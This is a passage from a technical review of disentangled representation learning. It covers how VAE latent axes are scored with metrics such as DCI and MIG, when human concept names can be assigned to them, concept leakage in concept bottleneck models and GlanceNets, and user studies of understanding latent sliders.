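The amount of red is zero in half the colours, half strength in a quarter and full strength in a quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The hue coordinate gives 1 bit of information about this amount, because it shows whether a colour contains any red. The brightness coordinate gives 0.5 bits, because it rules out one of the two non-zero amounts. The gap is the difference divided by the entropy, (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33, and it is the same for green and blue.

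In the other direction, the red, green and blue coordinates are equally informative about hue and equally informative about brightness, so every gap is 0. The red, green and blue code scores below 1 even against its own list, because the three amounts are not independent in these twelve colours. Knowing the amount of red gives about 0.25 bits of information about the amount of green. Joshi and colleagues report more generally that scores become less reliable when factors are correlated.

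Both lists are correct, but researchers using them would reach opposite conclusions about which model is disentangled. On the teapots, the β-VAE's completeness with the random forest was 0.90 for red, 0.96 for green and 0.97 for blue, which is a success by the dataset's own list. Yet a yellow teapot contains as much red light as a red one, and few people would mention that when describing it. The high scores show that the model found axes for the amounts of red, green and blue, which people don't usually name. If Eastwood and Williams had recorded hue and brightness instead, the same axes would probably have scored much lower.

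### Why the scores disagree

Which model ranks best often depends on the score used. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two image datasets, using six values of β and six code lengths, and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also reports different best models under different scores on 3D Shapes. DIP-VAE-II, a VAE with a penalty on correlated coordinates, scored highest on DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE (0.996), while the β-VAE scored highest on MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224).

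To find the reasons, Carbonneau and colleagues built codes by hand, so that they knew how each coordinate related to the factors. In one test, where the factors were angles, the code stored each angle as a sine and a cosine. MIG was 0.0, although the two coordinates encoded no other factor. DCI with random forests gave a disentanglement of 1.0 and a completeness of 0.7. Storing two or four plain copies of each angle also gave a MIG of 0.0, because the formula uses only the two coordinates most informative about each factor. Completeness was 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. A β-VAE that encodes the rotation of a dSprites shape in a pair of coordinates, as the one by Higgins and colleagues did, therefore gets a MIG at or near zero for rotation.

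Another group of scores can be too high. To calculate the FactorVAE score, one picks images that share the value of one factor, finds the coordinate that varies least among them, and checks whether that coordinate can be used to predict which factor was held fixed. Carbonneau and colleagues tested scores of this type on codes in which every coordinate mixed two factors. The scores stayed high, and an older one, introduced with the β-VAE, was still perfect when the two factors were mixed equally. This may partly explain why a model can score 0.996 on one measure and much lower on others.

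The tests revealed further problems:

- DCI with the lasso gave disentanglement and completeness above 0.3 to a code of pure noise, because the regressor finds accidental relations and the formulas compare them as if they were real.
- Scores that sort values into bins, including MIG, marked down a perfect code if the relation between coordinate and factor was strongly curved. Most images then fell into the middle bins.
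- A rotated code can keep the factors fully separate along directions that are not its coordinates, but the existing scores treat it as mixed.

*Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) addresses the last problem by estimating the directions that correspond to the factors and calculating MIG and the FactorVAE score along them. A high score supports naming a direction, but not naming any single coordinate.

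A low score is also ambiguous. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that MIG and SAP both shrink to zero as the code loses information about the factors. A MIG near zero may therefore mean size is spread over several coordinates, or that the model has barely encoded it. DCI's separate informativeness score can distinguish the two cases.

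An earlier review, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), concluded that the scores then in use did not reliably give disentangled codes a high value and entangled codes a low one. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend one of these scores, DCI with random forests, as the best general choice, although it is the slowest and needs careful tuning. When a code has more coordinates than factors, which is the usual case, Joshi and colleagues find no single score reliable for all encoders. They advise using several scores and comparing the results with those of control codes of the same length.

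Carbonneau and colleagues also advise reporting results for each factor separately, since an average can hide a bad one. Averaging over coordinates has the same problem. The β-VAE with an average disentanglement of 0.90 on the teapots had two coordinates that scored only 0.63 and 0.64, so anyone who wants to name one of those needs its individual score. Disentanglement also matters more than completeness for naming. The label "size" is accurate for each of two coordinates that follow only size, but it is inaccurate for a coordinate that follows both size and hue.

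### Assigning factors to coordinates automatically

A program can also use the table of importances behind the DCI scores to label each coordinate with the factor it predicts best. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) similarly uses correlations to match coordinates with known factors. An algorithm chooses the pairing with the strongest correlations overall, and the average correlation serves as a score. This would expose the shuffled size axis, whose correlation with size is 0.09.

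Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, automate the step for data that unfold over time. Their benchmark contains six datasets of video, audio and time series, each with several annotated factors. After training, a procedure called the Latent Exploration Stage assigns coordinates to factors in one of two ways:

1. It trains a classifier to predict each factor from the code, and takes the coordinates that matter most to that classifier.
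2. It swaps some coordinates between two samples, decodes the results, and has a separate trained model judge which factor changed. Many repetitions show which coordinates go with which factor.

The second way is slower, but it tests what the decoder does with the coordinates, while the first tests only what one can predict from them. For one existing model, automatic assignment raised two scores only slightly compared with matching by hand, from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71, so its main benefit is saving labour.

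Both methods can only assign names from a given list. If the list for a set of face videos includes sex but not hair length, they may label a hair-length coordinate as sex. For videos without annotations, Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model to generate the factors and their possible values. This removes the need for a human list, but the names then reflect that model's vocabulary. Scores that match SAE features with annotated concepts, covered in a later section, are also limited to the concepts on a list.

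Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, compare training runs instead of relying on recorded factors. Their method varies one coordinate at a time and records how much each feature of the decoder's output changes. Coordinates are numbered arbitrarily, so the fourth coordinate of one run may do what the seventh does in another. The method therefore matches coordinates across runs before averaging the results. From these averages, the researchers calculate an index of how cleanly the output features divide among the coordinates. Across seven datasets of tables and images, they found that the index agreed well with scores that require recorded factors.

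An axis that appears in every run may still combine properties that people treat as separate, as the "age/gender" axis does, so a researcher has to decide what to call it.

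## When can a human name be given to an axis?

Marconato and colleagues write G for the generative factors behind an image, M for the coordinates of the model's code, and H for one particular person's concepts. A name such as "size" belongs to a concept in H, and it can be given to a coordinate in M only if it keeps its meaning there.

Marconato and colleagues explain the test by imagining a person with a set of knobs and a display. Each knob controls one concept, such as the size of a cube, and the display shows the numbers in the model's code for the resulting image. If turning the size knob changes the fourth number, and no other knob affects that number, the person can call it "size". Unlike a traversal, turning the knobs tests the encoder.

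Each control has to change one concept by itself, which is rarely possible with a collection of photographs. If most of the large objects in the photographs are red, comparing large objects with small ones also means comparing red objects with others. A researcher who renders new images can avoid this by changing an object's size while keeping its colour the same. Two factors can therefore be correlated in a dataset and still have separate controls.

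### Two conditions for passing on a name

Marconato and colleagues call a code aligned if each coordinate that needs a name has the form

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) is the one factor assigned to coordinate j, μ_j is a function and N_j is random noise. The code has to meet two conditions:

- D1: as long as the assigned factor stays fixed, the coordinate does not change, whatever happens to the other factors.
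- D2: as the assigned factor increases, the average value of the coordinate either always rises or always falls.

The definition starts from G, on the simplifying assumption that the person understands some of the generative factors, but it applies equally to H.

Violations of D1 can be measured with PIDA (post-interventional disagreement), which Raphael Suter and colleagues introduced in 2019. One sets a factor G_i to a value g_i and records the distribution of a coordinate M_j while everything else varies. Then one also sets the other factors to chosen values and records the distribution again. PIDA is the difference d between the two distributions:

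PIDA = d( p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i, others = g_rest)) )

Here "do" marks values that somebody has set. The full score, EMPIDA, is the worst case over the settings of the other factors, averaged over the values g_i. A code counts as disentangled if every coordinate has some factor for which EMPIDA is zero.

For example, suppose that a coordinate equals s + 0.2h, where size s ranges from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, and hue h is −1 or 1 equally often. This example follows Suter and colleagues in using the difference between the two averages as d. With s fixed at 0.5, the coordinate averages 0.5. Also setting h = 1 raises it to 0.7, a difference of 0.2, and every other combination gives the same difference. EMPIDA is therefore 0.2 for size. For hue it is 1, because setting size can shift the average by up to 1. Size is the better match, but D1 still fails. Marconato and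 colleagues allow other choices of d, since a change of hue might spread out the values without changing their average.

They prove that D1 holds exactly when the code is disentangled in this sense, provided the noise terms are independent. Disentanglement therefore guarantees D1 but not D2. The shuffled sizes of the last section satisfy D1, and so does a coordinate that stores the distance of each size from the middle of the range. With six sizes, this coordinate is 2.5 for both the smallest and the largest. Only size affects it, but someone who sees 2.5 on the display cannot tell which of the two sizes the object has.

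To measure D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest setting a knob to many pairs of values and using a rank correlation to check whether larger differences in the concept go with larger differences in the average code. This can give a low score to an axis that meets D2. If a coordinate stores sizes 1 to 4 as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the order is preserved, but the rank correlation between the differences is only 0.77. For a single coordinate, it is simpler to correlate the ranks of the concept's values with the ranks of the coordinate's averages, which gives 1 or −1 exactly when D2 holds. Comparing differences is still useful for groups of coordinates, which have no single order.

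D2 accepts an axis whose values fall as size rises, so an axis on which 3 means tiny could also be named "size". Later work addresses direction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that several sound translations between a model's concepts and a person's can exist, some with opposite meanings, so a separate step has to select one. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires the model's concept to change in the same direction as the person's. A researcher can reverse the sign of the coordinate or label the axis "size (decreasing)".

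### Testing size and hue

In 3D Shapes, a researcher can show the encoder the object at all eight scales, in every combination of shape, orientation and hues. If a coordinate depends only on scale, and its average rises with each increase in scale, it meets both conditions for the recorded factor. If the coordinate also changes when a cube is replaced by a cylinder of the same scale, D1 fails.

The 3D Shapes dataset never varies the object's distance from the camera, so the researcher also needs a way to vary it. If changing the distance changes the coordinate, D1 fails for "size of the object", although it can still hold for "size in the picture".

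The name "object size" can still be acceptable for some purposes. Marconato and colleagues allow alignment to be limited to the concepts and values that people and the model exchange. In their example, a classifier that judges the ripeness of apples needs a colour concept that works for red, but the concept may not have to work for blue. Similarly, "object size" is acceptable in a program that handles only 3D Shapes pictures.

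Hue is harder because a single axis has to cut the colour circle somewhere, and D2 needs a matching cut in the recorded hues. 3D Shapes already has one because it numbers its ten hues starting from red.

Where the hue circle is cut can decide the result. Suppose the ten hues are numbered from 0 (red) to 9, but a model's axis starts at green, runs through blue, purple and red, and ends at a yellowish green. The axis follows the circle as steadily as the dataset's numbering does. But its values for hues 0 to 9 are 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its rank correlation with the recorded hue is −0.45. The axis therefore fails D2, though it would pass if the dataset's numbering began at green. If the images contain only walls from green to purple, the cut can be placed outside that range, and D2 becomes a fair test.

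### Groups of coordinates and linked concepts

For cases like the full hue circle, Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to blocks, which are groups of coordinates that share one name or a few related names. Under the block version of D1, each block may depend on only one group of concepts. The block version of D2 requires that the average code determine the concept's value and that a person be able to anticipate how the code changes when the concept does. It does not require a steady rise. Two coordinates that store the cosine and sine of the hue angle meet these requirements, so the pair can be named "hue".

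Blocks also suit concepts with no order, such as shape. A model might use three coordinates, one each for square, ellipse and heart, and set the right one to 1 and the others to 0. A block can determine a concept but encode it in a way that is too complicated for people to follow. Marconato and colleagues give the example of storing an object's position through a conformal map, which preserves angles but distorts distances.

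*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) studies subspaces, or sets of directions, rather than single coordinates. It argues that disentanglement measures assume known factors with one dimension each, which does not hold for complex concepts learned from natural data. But it adds that no measure can show good separation if the concepts themselves are fundamentally entangled.

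Some concepts affect each other, as when heating a metal bar changes its colour. Suppose a code has one coordinate for the bar's temperature in Celsius, one for its temperature in Fahrenheit and one for its colour. Heating the bar changes all three coordinates, while painting it changes only the colour coordinate. The code therefore changes in the same way as the person's concepts, and Marconato and colleagues prove that block alignment is enough for this.

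Even when a "temperature" axis passes the knob test perfectly, editing the code can still give a result that does not match the names. If the model has no link from the two temperature coordinates to colour, raising them leaves the colour coordinate at its old value. The decoder may then draw a very hot bar that is still grey, and the bar may never glow anywhere along the traversal. To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues require a causal abstraction, which means that changing a concept and then translating the result into code must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change directly in the code.

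### Concept leakage

Researchers can also train the coordinates on labels for the concepts they want. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts from the image and then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. But a coordinate trained on correct labels for one concept can still carry information about another, a failure known as concept leakage.

One way to test whether shape and size codes also contain information about position is to train an encoder to learn shape and size from dSprites images in which the sprite is always in the centre. A second classifier then receives only the shape and size codes of sprites in other places and predicts where each sprite is. If the codes contain only shape and size, the classifier can do no better than guess. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *GlanceNets*, with rotation as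 a third varying factor. On a leakage scale from 0% (guessing) to 100% (perfect classification), a concept bottleneck model scored 80%.

Suppose an encoder measures a sprite's width by doubling the distance from the middle of the picture to the sprite's right edge. If the sprite is centred and 10 pixels wide, its right edge is 5 pixels from the middle, so the encoder gets 10, which is correct. If the sprite moves 8 pixels to the right, its edge is 13 pixels from the middle, and the encoder gets 26. The "size" coordinate therefore depends on position as well as width. More labelled images of centred sprites would not expose the error, because the rule is correct for all of them.

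Marconato and colleagues define leakage Λ as the gain in average log-likelihood when the best possible classifier uses the code rather than class frequencies alone. For a noiseless encoder, this equals the mutual information between the code and the class. If the two classes are equally common and the code lets the classifier identify each correctly 80% of the time, with no further information about which answers are right, Λ is about 0.28 bits.

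They prove that Λ is zero if the code contains no information about the factors it should ignore. Λ can also be zero when the code does contain such information, although they claim otherwise. Suppose the "size" coordinate contains information about a sprite's vertical position, and the class depends only on whether the sprite is on the left or the right. The code does not help to predict the class, so Λ is zero, although D1 fails. A result of zero therefore rules out leakage only for the class tested.

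Leakage can also occur on ordinary images. Marconato and colleagues discuss a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail", which do not distinguish them. If the fur coordinate is typically 0.8 for cats and 0.9 for dogs (invented values), the next layer can still tell the animals apart. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues attributed such leakage to storing yes-or-no concepts as continuous numbers. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to a failure of D1, because the coordinate also follows some other factor that differs between cats and dogs. Rounding the coordinate to 0 or 1 would remove the difference in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that use such rounding. But rounding would be a poor remedy for a concept like size, whose intermediate values are useful.

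Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on datasets including dSprites and 3D Shapes, and finds models with similar accuracy but different leakage. It proposes two scores. The concepts-task score measures how much more information a predicted concept contains about the class than the concept's true value does. The interconcept score measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. A "size" coordinate that depends partly on hue could therefore raise the interconcept score even if neither concept matters for the class.

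*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four kinds of model, with one random seed each. The concepts-task score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a model that represents each concept with a list of numbers. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so the low score is weak evidence of how clean those concepts are. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

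### Building the match into training

The GlanceNet is a VAE designed to align its latent factors with human concepts. One part of its code learns from concept labels, and only this part feeds the classifier. The rest stores whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, images of a robot arm and celebrity photographs, using concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons and comparable accuracy in 14. With all the celebrity photographs labelled, the alignment gap was almost 8 percentage points.

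They measured alignment with the linear version of DCI. A perfect score implies both D1 and D2, but the score can be lower for an axis that rises steadily with a factor but not in a straight line. For the celebrity photographs, they kept only the ten of 40 attributes that the bottleneck model could fit well, so the comparison favours concepts that are easy to learn. The score measures alignment with recorded factors, not with any particular person's concepts.

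To prevent leakage, a GlanceNet checks whether an image resembles its training data and gives no prediction if it does not. One test used two coordinates trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s to classify the other digits as odd or even. The bottleneck model leaked about 28%, which corresponds to 64% correct answers, while the GlanceNet leaked about 2%. On the dSprites task, the GlanceNet's leakage was negligible. Without the check, its leakage rose to about 30% on the digits and 98% on dSprites.

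The check therefore accounted for most of the result, and the way leakage was scored also contributed. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits, and each rejected image received a random answer, so these images could not raise the accuracy above chance. Rejecting images makes the model's predictions safer but does not remove the unwanted information from the code. A "size" coordinate may still depend on position in the rejected images, so its name is reliable only for images that pass the check.

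Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object to matching one coordinate with one concept. They argue that hair colour and texture are better candidates for basic factors, and that a concept such as "black hair" combines several of them. In the celebrity photographs, "black hair" and "blonde hair" are separate concepts, but people with either may have equally straight hair. The CoLiDR model first learns a disentangled code of 64 or 512 coordinates. A small network transforms each coordinate separately, and the model, trained on concept labels, computes each concept as a weighted sum of the results. A reverse step reconstructs the code from the concepts, which keeps code and concepts consistent.

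CoLiDR suits axes that are narrower than any concept people name, because it names combinations of axes. Its gain in accuracy was small on the celebrity photographs, where it got 3.75% of concepts wrong, compared with 3.79% for a GlanceNet and 3.78% for a bottleneck model. On animal photographs with cluttered backgrounds, the bottleneck model did best, with an error rate of 33%, compared with 36% for CoLiDR and 44% for the GlanceNet. Sinha and colleagues did not study leakage, so they ran the GlanceNet without its check for unfamiliar images, and their results don't show how much CoLiDR leaks.

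The CoLiDR paper's larger result comes from comparing heatmaps of the image regions that mattered for each concept with reference regions. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. For simple concepts, the overlap was 0.74 for CoLiDR's two most important coordinates and 0.31 for the bottleneck model. For all concepts, it was 0.63 and 0.24. This is good evidence that CoLiDR's coordinates respond to the right part of the face, but weaker evidence that their names are correct. "Black hair" and "wavy hair" occupy the same region, so a coordinate could have a perfect heatmap and the wrong name.

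*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a user to correct the match between a model's codes and human concepts after training. The model has a set of slots for each category, and each slot should represent one value, such as "blue" or "pentagon". It trains on pairs of images that share known properties, such as two objects in different shades of blue. Exchanging the codes for the shared properties within each pair encourages the model to put both shades in the same slot. After training, the user can look at the typical image for each slot and tell the model to stop using a slot or to move some images to another.

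Stammer and colleagues tested this on drawings of geometric shapes in four colours and two sizes. Before correction, a decision tree could read the properties from the codes with an average accuracy of 99.92%, even though in two runs the model had bound pentagons and circles to the same slot. After correction, the accuracy was 100%. Properties can therefore be read accurately from a code even when no single name fits one of its slots. The model could also learn a new shape, the half-circle, in an empty slot. But the researchers simulated the user's feedback and assumed it was valid, so the experiment does not show whether real users would notice such errors or agree on how to fix them.

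### How many labels does this take?

*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compared concept bottlenecks with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, both needed labels or pairing information for almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% average accuracy in predicting concepts. In the GlanceNets experiments, however, alignment on dSprites was very high with only 1% of the images labelled. Part of the difference may come from measuring alignment rather than accuracy, since an axis can rise steadily with a sprite's horizontal position and still be too imprecise to identify which of 32 positions the sprite is in.

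Kazhdan and colleagues also found that the VAEs struggled with concepts that change few pixels. When the researchers made position vary over a wider range, the VAEs became much worse at learning the other concepts, while the bottleneck models were much less affected. The researchers call a concept "loud" if it changes the pixels a lot, and note that the loudness of a colour concept depends on which colours occur. A VAE might therefore learn "wall hue" from red and blue walls but miss it if all the walls are similar shades of beige.

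A third method extracts concepts from a trained classifier. It used only 500 labelled images, but its accuracy for a concept fell as the classifier's task depended less on that concept. A classifier that only has to recognise shapes may encode too little information about size to justify naming any coordinate "size".

### Whose concepts, and can they change?

The definition is hard to apply mainly because nobody can observe H directly. Researchers have to estimate a person's concepts from that person's answers, and the earlier evidence on differences between people suggests that one person's answers may not substitute for another's. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that annotations from online sources or language models may omit a concept or mix several meanings. Most crowd workers can label cats and dogs but not signs of disease.

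Naming the axes can also require many labelled examples. If a model's code mixes ten yes-or-no concepts in a complicated way, translating it may take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples, one for each combination of concepts. If the code is already aligned with the concepts, about ten are enough, because changing each concept once shows which coordinate changes with it. Marconato and colleagues propose training on general annotations first, then adjusting the model with a few answers from the intended user. They leave open how to estimate alignment without a full set of annotations.

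These problems make exact alignment with every user unrealistic, but Marconato and colleagues require only approximate alignment, since people communicate well without fully agreeing on what words mean. How much misalignment is acceptable depends on the use. A photo editor's "size" slider can be slightly wrong without much harm, but a robot that uses the same coordinate to decide how far to open its gripper can tolerate less error.

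A different objection is that H can grow. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) presents CLAP, a model designed to find factors that predict a disease in medical images, even if no one has named them. The only labels it needs are the disease labels. Taeb and colleagues prove that CLAP can recover the underlying factors, apart from their order and scale, if the factors are independent among patients with the same disease labels and their distribution differs enough between diseases. A doctor can then study the traversals and may learn a sign of disease that no textbook describes.

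New concepts can also change old ones. *Concept frustration* (2026) argues that a concept derived from a model can reveal relations between known concepts that contradict people's expectations, which gives a reason to revise the vocabulary. For example, a child who groups whales with fish may stop doing so after learning which animals breathe air. A test against the current H could therefore reject an axis that people would later find useful.

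This is a good reason to keep an axis that has no name yet, but it does not justify giving the axis an existing name. If a doctor learns a new property only from an axis's traversal, the axis matches the doctor's new concept almost by construction. Calling it "heart size" would still mislead colleagues who learned that term from measurements of real hearts. Giving the axis a new name and sharing the images that taught the doctor the property would avoid this confusion. Colleagues could learn the property from those images and rank X-rays they have not seen by it, and the researcher could compare their rankings with the encoder's values.

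## How well do people understand axes from images alone?

A doctor who can rank new X-rays by a property learned from a traversal understands the axis in one sense, even without a word for it. Experiments with people have tested several such senses, and it helps to keep four abilities apart:

- Using an axis means setting its value so as to get a wanted picture.
- Recognising it means picking out the same change, or the same shared property, in new pictures.
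- Predicting means stating, before the answer appears, how a picture will change or what value a new image will get.
- Naming means giving a word that other people would also give.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross and colleagues mainly tested whether people could use the axes. In their task, interactive reconstruction, participants see two pictures that the decoder generated from two random codes. One is the target. The other has a slider for each coordinate of its code, and moving a slider redraws the picture immediately. A percentage shows how closely the two pictures match. Participants have to raise it to 90%, but may skip a target after 30 seconds of trying. The researchers expected people to work faster and more reliably if they knew what each slider did.

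They used dSprites and a dataset of their own, Sinelines. Each item in Sinelines is a curve of 64 points, the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the slope and height of the line, and the amplitude, frequency and phase (where in its cycle the wave starts) of the wave.

Each dataset had three models with five coordinates each: one whose sliders set the true factors, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder. Fifteen people recruited online for each dataset tried all three models in random order, with five targets per model. The table gives the share of targets they reached, alongside the disentanglement score from DCI.

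| Model | DCI, dSprites | Completed, dSprites | DCI, Sinelines | Completed, Sinelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The gap between the true factors and the autoencoder is large on both datasets, and it is significant even at the strict threshold of p < 0.00011, which the researchers adopted because they ran 435 statistical tests. It is less certain that the VAE falls between the two. Even with the true factors, participants missed a quarter of the dSprites targets, although almost everyone understands size and position. Some of those failures probably reflect the time limit and the 90% threshold, so completion rates don't measure understanding alone.

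The VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.40 on both datasets, but people found it harder on dSprites than on Sinelines. On dSprites they rated it nearly as difficult as the autoencoder, with both averages above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. On Sinelines they rated it about as easy as the true factors (4.1 against 4.0). A small pilot, in which three graduate students thought aloud as they worked, suggests a reason. The student with the Sinelines VAE quickly found one dial for the slope and another for the height, and had trouble only with the "squiggliness". The student with the dSprites VAE found that two dials "are moving the object in the diagonal way".

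Suppose one dial moves the sprite up and to the right, and another moves it down and to the right. To shift the sprite 10 pixels to the right, the user has to turn each dial far enough to move it about 7.1 pixels along its diagonal. Both dials work reliably, and a patient user can put the sprite anywhere. The user can even describe what each dial does, but the axes are awkward to name because people describe position by height and distance to the side, and have no everyday word for how far up and to the right something is. The real dials were also nonlinear, which made their effects harder to predict, and the student resorted to trial and error.

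### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to test models on images without recorded factors. They lowered the required agreement to 75% and let people skip after 45 seconds. Each of the 105 participants worked with one model, giving 15 people per model, and had seven targets.

With five coordinates, people reached 38% of the targets using the plain autoencoder, 40% using the VAE and 51% using InfoGAN. They reached 62% using β-TCVAE, which, like FactorVAE, penalises dependence between coordinates. They did best, at 73%, using a semi-supervised β-TCVAE that was trained with digit labels and had a separate ten-way switch for choosing the digit.

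The clearest success thus came from a model whose designers had built in a human concept. In a further study, ten students thought aloud while using the autoencoder, β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model, and all ten commented on being able to choose the number. These results support the view that disentanglement training makes codes easier to understand, but the improvement from purely unsupervised training is smaller, and less certain because only 15 people tested each model.

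The published figures probably understate the differences between models, because the researchers excluded anyone who rebuilt none of the seven digits. When the models had ten coordinates, this rule kept 88% of the people who used the semi-supervised model but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder. The completion rates among those who remained were 0.71 and 0.35. Counting the excluded people as zeros lowers the rates to about 0.62 and 0.15. These lower figures are also imperfect, because some participants had given up and others never noticed the switch for the digit.

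The interface also let people type a label beside each slider. These are some of the labels from the five students who used the five-coordinate versions ("cw" and "ccw" stand for clockwise and counterclockwise):

| Coordinate | Labels |
|---|---|
| Semi-supervised, digit switch | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Semi-supervised, second slider | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
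| Semi-supervised, fifth slider | "left", "Thick", "paint black", "line thickness/focus but white" |
| β-TCVAE, fourth slider | "add bottom left", "3-5-6", "3-5-blob" |
| β-TCVAE, fifth slider | "ccw", "6-7", "7-6?" |
| Autoencoder, second slider | "thickness" |

All the students labelled at least one of the semi-supervised model's coordinates and at least one of β-TCVAE's. On average, only 20% of the students labelled any given coordinate of the autoencoder.

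Labels such as "6-7" refer to the pictures at the two ends of the slider without naming the property that changes. Two students independently labelled the fifth β-TCVAE slider with the same pair of digits, so they apparently recognised the same change without having a name for it. One student compared working with this model to a game in which "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

Even similar words can lead to different predictions. Both "rotation" and "skew" fit a handwritten 1 that leans over, but rotating a perfectly round zero leaves it looking the same, while skewing it produces a slanted oval. Someone who accepts "rotation" for the second slider of the semi-supervised model would therefore expect a different picture of that zero than someone who accepts "skew".

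### Can people succeed without understanding?

A person can also solve the reconstruction task by moving each slider in turn until the agreement percentage stops rising, then repeating the process. Several students did this when they could not work out what the sliders meant. One found it easy enough to "hold a conversation" at the same time. People may therefore have done better with some models only because this blind search worked better there.

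Ross and colleagues consider the objection that the easier models draw a smaller variety of pictures, so people soon find the target by chance. They use reconstruction error as a rough guide to variety, since a model that can draw more kinds of digits reproduces new ones more accurately. The semi-supervised model had a lower error than β-TCVAE (20.8 against 25.4), which suggests more variety, but people did better with it. On Sinelines, the true-factor model reproduces every curve exactly and still had the highest completion rate. People also improved most consistently over successive targets with the true-factor and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

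These are good reasons to think the task largely measures understanding. Students who understood a slider reported knowing which way to move it before they touched it, which is a form of prediction. But the task does not record such predictions separately from successful search, and its completion rate covers a whole set of sliders. A code with four clear coordinates and one obscure one might still have a high completion rate, and the rate alone would not show which coordinate should go unnamed. The choice of similarity percentage also matters, since eight of the ten students complained that it did not match their own sense of how similar two digits looked.

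### Judging one axis from pictures

Readers of a paper usually have no sliders, only a row of pictures for each coordinate, so Ross and colleagues gave other participants a single-dimension task closer to that situation for comparison. The participant sees one picture and decides whether a given coordinate is low, medium or high in it. Low means between the 1st and 5th percentiles of the coordinate's values, medium between the 48th and 52nd, and high between the 95th and 99th. Each participant answers two questions per coordinate, or ten per model, and sees the correct answer after each one.

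To help participants, one version of the task showed traversals, with seven pictures for each of five random starting codes. The other version showed exemplars, in three groups of eight with low, medium and high values. Fifteen people did each version for each dataset.

The task did not clearly separate the models. On dSprites with exemplars, people got 75% right for the true factors and 61% for the autoencoder, but on Sinelines with exemplars they got 65% right for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder. Neither difference passes the corrected significance threshold, so there is no firm evidence that the autoencoder is easier to judge. The task is still a poor guide to which axes people understand, because its results do not distinguish the slope of a line from an arbitrary mixture of slope, height and wave.

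People's confidence in their answers and their agreement with the statement "The dial makes sense" were also almost identical across models. But with the sliders, people found the autoencoder much harder than the true factors.

The pilot students' remarks explain how an axis without a clear meaning could score so well. The students compared the new picture with the examples and chose the group it most resembled. One had started by forming hypotheses about what the coordinates meant, but found them irrelevant to the answers. On Sinelines, the autoencoder's high examples sometimes all looked alike, and so did its low examples, which made matching trivially easy. The task asks people to predict the coordinate's value, but they could answer by recognising a resemblance. The StylEx animation-matching test described earlier also tests recognition.

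The true factors lost points for a different reason. People were right nearly every time about shape, scale and slope, but for rotation and phase they were close to the 33% that guessing would give, because low and high values of those two factors look alike. Rotation runs from 0 to 360 degrees, so low values (about 4 to 18 degrees) and high values (about 342 to 356) are both slight tilts from upright, in opposite directions. Medium values, near 180 degrees, turn a heart upside down but leave a square or an ellipse looking almost upright. Phase on Sinelines has the same problem, because a wave that starts at the end of its cycle looks like one that starts at the beginning.

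Some true factors of Sinelines are also hard to see because their effects depend on other factors. If the amplitude z₃ is zero, changing the frequency z₄ does not change the image, and if the frequency is very low, a larger amplitude looks like a steeper slope. An image may therefore contain too little information to determine the value of even an ordinary factor.

Layout made a difference too. In traversals of dSprites, people answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position. The sprite moved from left to right, the same direction in which the pictures were arranged, which may have made its movement harder to notice. With exemplars, accuracy was intermediate for both positions. Arranging the pictures in a traversal vertically might make sideways movement easier to see.

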